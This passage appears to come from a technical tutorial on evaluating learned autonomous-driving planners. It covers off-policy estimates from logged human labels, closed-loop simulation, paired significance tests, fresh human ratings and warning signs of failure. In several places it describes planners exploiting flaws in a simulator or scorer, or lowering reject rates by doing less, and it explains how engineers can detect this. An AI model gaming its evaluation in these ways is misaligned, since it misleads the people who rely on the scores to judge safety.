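The 100 labels are roughly as informative as 83 labels on the new policy's own decisions. If the new policy chose "go" 90% of the time, they would be only about as informative as 25.

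Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to language models in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, using answers that people have ranked. They prove that the weighted estimate is unbiased, but warn that its variance can be high when the two policies differ. One alternative is to train a model of acceptance and average its predictions over the new policy's decisions. This needs no weights, but the model's errors carry over into the estimate. Their "doubly robust" estimate starts from that average and adds the weighted average of the model's errors on the logged labels. It is unbiased if either the acceptance model or the logging probabilities are right. For example, a model that predicts acceptance rates of 85%, 85% and 40% in scene A gives an estimate of 83%, and the correction brings it back to 84%.

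All the weighted estimates need the logging policy's probabilities. A driving planner that always follows its highest-confidence path gives that path a probability of one and every other path zero, so the log has no labels for estimating the others. Engineers can also check that the weights average about 1. An average of 0.9 suggests that a tenth of the new policy's decisions are missing from the log, and the formula above counts those as rejects.

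The estimate for scene A covers one decision at a time, in states that the old system reached. To estimate what would happen over a whole drive, we multiply the weights of all its decisions. If every step is like scene A and the logged car waits 20 times in a row, the drive's weight is $1.4^{20}\approx 840$. One such drive can dominate the estimate. If the choices at each step are independent, 100 logged drives of 20 decisions have an effective sample size of under 3. With 50 decisions per drive, about 9,400 logged drives are needed to match a single drive by the new policy.

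*Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the number of runs needed can grow as $2^H$ for runs of $H$ steps, even when the estimate is divided by the total weight to reduce variance. Another common remedy is to weight each reward only by the decisions made up to that point, but Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) show in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that this doesn't always reduce the variance. For a driving log, it is probably best to use the one-step estimate and study longer effects in simulation.

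### Closed-loop simulation

In a closed-loop simulation, the policy's own actions determine what situations it faces next, but the result also depends on how the simulated traffic behaves. The traffic can replay its recorded movements, as in the takeover-log study, or react to the policy using either fixed rules or a model trained on recorded driving.

Replay is realistic only while the policy drives much as the logged car did. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2026) contains 2,636 scenes in which the car departs from the log in ways that other drivers could reasonably handle. With replayed traffic, the car and another road user collided in 83.46% of them. The researchers chose the scenes to create conflicts, so the rate would be much lower in ordinary driving, but replay clearly can produce crashes that real drivers would have avoided, and these count against the policy. Replay can also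 make a policy look better than it is. If another driver in the log braked to let the logged car merge, that driver's car brakes in replay too, even if the policy merges without checking for a gap.

Rule-based traffic has different faults. The driving benchmark nuPlan, described in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), uses a rule that sets each car's speed from the car ahead. Its pedestrians and cyclists don't react, because their behaviour is hard to model. In *When Planners Meet Reality*, Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) point out that such cars ignore a vehicle trying to enter their lane, then brake too hard once it has merged. An aggressive planner can exploit this passivity.

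The traffic model has a large effect on scores. In *CaRL* (2025), the same recorded human path scored 93.5 out of 100 on nuPlan with replayed traffic and 80.3 with rule-based traffic. Part of that drop is unfair to the human driver, because a recording can't respond to the new traffic. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the rules with a learned traffic model and tested the same planners on hard scenes.

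| Planner | Rule-based traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 68.83 | 75.70 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 60.34 | 73.41 |
| Recorded human path | 68.80 | 85.85 |

PDM-Closed is the best of the four in one column and the worst in the other. Tests with learned traffic also give conflicting results. Most learned planners improved in the tests by Peng and colleagues, but Hagedorn and colleagues used a different traffic model and found that nearly all of their 14 planners scored worse. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends at least two kinds of test, one based on real logs and one with reactive traffic. Engineers can watch the scenes where the two disagree to see whether the planner or the simulated traffic was at fault.

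### Whether a difference could be chance

In the takeover-log study, the full method passed 81.60% of 587 scenes, or 479, while direct optimisation against the scorer passed 77.34%, or 454. If these were two independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.816\times0.184+0.773\times0.227}{587}}\approx 0.0235.$$

The gap of 4.26 points is about 1.8 standard errors, and equally good planners would differ by at least that much about 7% of the time.

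But both planners drove the same scenes, so the samples aren't independent. Scenes that both planners passed or both failed don't show which planner is better. If $b$ is the number of scenes that only the full method passed and $c$ is the number that only the other method passed, a paired test divides $b-c$ by its standard error, $\sqrt{b+c}$. We know that $b-c=25$, but the result also depends on $b+c$.

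| Scenes where the results differ | Only full method passed | Only direct optimisation passed | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (fewest possible) | 25 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 65 | 45 | 20 | 3.1 |
| 161 | 93 | 68 | 2.0 |
| 241 (most possible) | 133 | 108 | 1.6 |

Ren and colleagues don't report how many scenes the two planners' results differ in. If their failures were unrelated, the number would be about 192. Both planners probably fail in many of the same hard scenes, so the true number is likely to be lower and the evidence somewhat stronger than 1.8 standard errors. The improvement over the deployed planner, which passed 416 scenes, is much clearer, at 3.8 standard errors even with the most unfavourable count.

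The results of some of the smaller experiments in the study are less certain. If the results being compared are treated as independent samples, the drop from using five random path variants instead of three is only 1.2 standard errors, while the lead of unpaired over paired labels is 2.1. These calculations also assume that the scenes are independent of each other and that retraining would give the same planner, though the study reports no repeated training runs.

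Rao and colleagues report their results more usefully. The original planner scored zero in 198 of 12,146 scenes. Averaged over three random seeds, their search method fixed 102 of those but caused 41 new zeros in other scenes. They calculated error margins by resampling 44 whole driving logs, because scenes from the same log tend to be alike. The count of new failures is particularly useful for safety, since reporting only the net improvement of 61 could hide them.

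Engineers also need to check that ordinary driving hasn't got worse. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) describes a suitable paired test. A policy passes only if the lower confidence bound on its difference from the reference is no worse than −5 percentage points, after allowing for the number of policies compared. A five-point margin would be far too large for collisions, so a fleet would need a much smaller one and many more scenes.

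Real robots rarely get hundreds of trials. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeds in 15 of 18 attempts at a pancake task and another in 11 of 17. Despite the 19-point gap, the second policy has an 11% chance of being the better one. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) found that grading partial progress helps. Its method lets engineers check results as they arrive and stop early, and it needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard tests with a fixed number.

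### Fresh human ratings

The most direct test is to ask people to accept or reject the new policy's decisions. Raters should see clips from the old and new policies in random order without knowing which is which, as in PreSa's small driving trial. They should preferably be people who did not label the training data, because the policy may have learned the labellers' habits. They should use the original written standard and also judge some of the original clips, so that engineers can tell whether they are stricter than the original labellers. Detecting a rise in acceptance from 73% to 84% with 80% probability takes about 215 independent ratings per policy, and smaller improvements take many more.

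Reusing ratings of other paths in the same scenes takes less work. In Waymo's dataset of rare situations, Xu and colleagues compare a planner's path with the three that raters scored. If the path is close enough to one of them, it gets that path's score. At higher speeds, it must be within 1.8 metres sideways and 7.2 metres along the road at five seconds. Beyond those limits the score decays, so a path 9 metres ahead of one rated 10 gets 5.6 at five seconds. The method takes the best match, averages the results at three and five seconds, and raises any score below 4 to 4.

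However, no rater has seen the planner's own path, and a shift of 1.8 metres can mean hitting a cyclist instead of passing one. The floor also gives a dangerous path the same score of 4 as a harmless one that nobody rated. Still, the score measures something that distance from a single human path misses, since the two measures were only mildly correlated across 19 submissions.

In *VL-DPO*, Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026) tested a driving model against these held-out ratings after training it with DPO on pairs chosen by a vision-language model. DPO alone raised the score from 7.29 to 7.44, but the average distance from the raters' preferred path grew from 3.11 to 3.79 metres. The larger distance may mean that the model was drifting away from human driving, which the score alone would not have revealed. Imitating the highest-rated paths first and then applying DPO raised the score to 8.16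 and cut the distance to 2.88 metres.

### Signs of failure

Three warning signs are worth tracking throughout training and testing:

- **The implied reward of accepted decisions falls.** In scene A, the 70/25/5 policy gives accepts an average implied reward of +0.07 and rejects −0.80. After the shift to reversing, these fall to −2.23 and −3.10. The gap between them is unchanged, but the policy has abandoned the decisions people accepted. A small fall can be harmless if the policy is only choosing among several good options.
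- **More actions are unlike any in the log.** Engineers can measure the distance from each proposed action to the nearest logged action in similar states, and compare the new policy with the old one. They should watch the most unusual cases as well as the average, since one new manoeuvre may be good and another may be a scorer's mistake.
- **Rejects fall only because the system does less.** A car that always waited in scene A would have an acceptance rate of 90%, better than the 84% of the new policy, and would never turn left. Wang and colleagues found that progress along the route predicted closed-loop driving scores better than collision avoidance did, with rank correlations of 0.83 and 0.45, though they had only eight planners. Engineers should report completed routes and waiting time next to the reject rate.
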